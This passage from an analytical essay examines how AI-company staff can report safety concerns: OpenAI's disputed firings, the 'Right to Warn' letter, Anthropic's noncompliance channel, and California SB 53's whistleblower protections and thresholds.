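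Both sides could be partly right. Three people who talked to outsiders every day may well have broken a rule about information, especially since they say OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along. OpenAI may also have enforced the rule more strictly against people whose outside contacts it disliked. An investigator could test this by checking how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule. Nobody outside OpenAI has reported that comparison.

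The accounts also don't establish whether OpenAI was punishing the three, or for what. None of them described a specific risk report that led to the dismissal. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, but what OpenAI told him and Korbak concerned contact with outsiders. Staff who read about the case could reasonably conclude that reporting a fault to a manager is safe but talking to an evaluator is not. They could also decide to do neither, as the letter warns.

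In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the researchers had leaked. One of the two, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. He also said he had sent board members a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his firing. If his account is accurate, this is the clearest case of a company punishing someone for escalating a concern.

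In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but she could also have been fired for unrelated misconduct, and outsiders have no documents that would show which happened.

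### What staff can report, and to whom

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Most had left their companies, and several signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many dangers from AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using contracts that ban criticism, to provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure if that route failed.

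A month before the letter, the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, and its *Preparedness Framework* directs employees to that policy if they suspect a violation or object to how staff are applying the framework. OpenAI also runs an anonymous hotline.

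Since version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic has promised staff an anonymous way to report possible noncompliance with that policy. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if they concern the officer's own conduct. The exception matters because the officer is one of the two people who decide on Anthropic's Risk Reports. The company updated its separate policy on noncompliance reporting and retaliation in March 2026, a month after version 3 took effect.

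California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned some of these promises into law. It protects employees at developers of the most advanced models whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

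The largest developers must also offer these employees an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons.

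This standard would be hard for OpenAI to meet if it applied to the October firings. But SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among its recipients, so it would not protect talking to METR in itself. The three would have to show that concerns they had raised with managers or officials contributed to the decision to fire them. They did not mention the law in their letter.

SB 53 probably wouldn't help Shane Jones either, because he was testing in his own time and offensive pictures are far less serious than a catastrophe.

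### Whether staff can report a risk that the company has accepted

Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic thinks there is a 3% chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe. The Risk Report puts the chance at 1% and argues that the benefits justify the risk. If the report deals with the higher estimate honestly and the right people approve it, Anthropic has followed its policy, so the evaluator has no breach to report despite disagreeing with the decision.

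Under version 2, the evaluator would have had a stronger case, because going ahead with inadequate safeguards would have broken Anthropic's promise to pause. When a company may weigh risks against benefits, the same facts support only a complaint about its judgement. The wording affects escalation in this way regardless of deadlines, bonuses or the chief executive's mood. The size of the effect depends on how often staff would have used the noncompliance channel for such disputes. They can still object by commenting on a draft report.

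Staff could still report problems with how the company reached its decision, such as a missing explanation of the benefits, approval by the wrong person, or a colleague deleting the 3% estimate from the draft. The deletion is more serious under SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a breach of the company's policy can also break the law.

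SB 53 protects people who report a danger, with no exception for dangers that come with benefits. An employee could therefore report a risk that the company had accepted under its own rules, but it would be difficult to prove that the danger is specific and substantial. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it lists the kinds of incident that qualify. It doesn't specify whether a 3% chance of such an incident would be substantial.

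The pharmacy assistant would fall far short of that threshold because children would receive wrong doses one at a time, in separate homes. The law probably would not cover the tester's job either. If the company had falsely told customers that the doses were accurate, the tester might have a consumer protection violation to report, and California's older whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws. If an executive had openly accepted the risk under a benefit test, the tester might have only a bad decision to report.

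### How much weight the accounts can bear

People who resign in protest are probably not typical of their colleagues, but staying is weak evidence that someone is content. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and kept his job, and more than 1,100 people signed a letter about the pace of their own industry. Others may stay because they think they can do more good inside, or because they need the salary. Mills's sources are useful because they describe a debate that was still going on, though readers cannot tell how she found them or what share of staff agrees with them.

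Money could affect the testimony in either direction. Some online critics quoted by 凤凰网 wanted everyone who leaves on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold, since acting on principle is easier for the wealthy. Wealth also makes it easier to speak honestly, and an employee who still holds shares loses money if the criticism hurts the company. Disclosure would help readers judge the speaker's incentives, but the accuracy of Robinson's account of when the alert happened doesn't depend on what he owns.

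Confidentiality limits what both sides can publish. Former employees risk a lawsuit if they publish documents, and Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from his material even while he worked at OpenAI. A company may have sound legal reasons not to publish a personnel file. Missing details therefore count only slightly against either side. The most reliable accounts are those that somebody could check, such as Jones's pictures or the Bing test that Microsoft eventually confirmed. Claims about why an executive decided something are much weaker, because most of these speakers were not present for the decisions.

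None of these people blamed a written innovation mandate. Leike blamed his leaders' priorities, Jones a shortage of staff, Robinson a culture of sprinting, and Coxon the race. Mills's sources worried about profits. The three employees OpenAI fired did complain about written rules, but they said the rules were unclear and asked for more of them.

This agreement is some evidence, though not strong, that wording matters less than pressure from leaders and competitors. People may not notice when wording changes their own decisions. Robert Lund, who made the decision himself, took several days to realise that the burden of proof had shifted the night before the Challenger launch.
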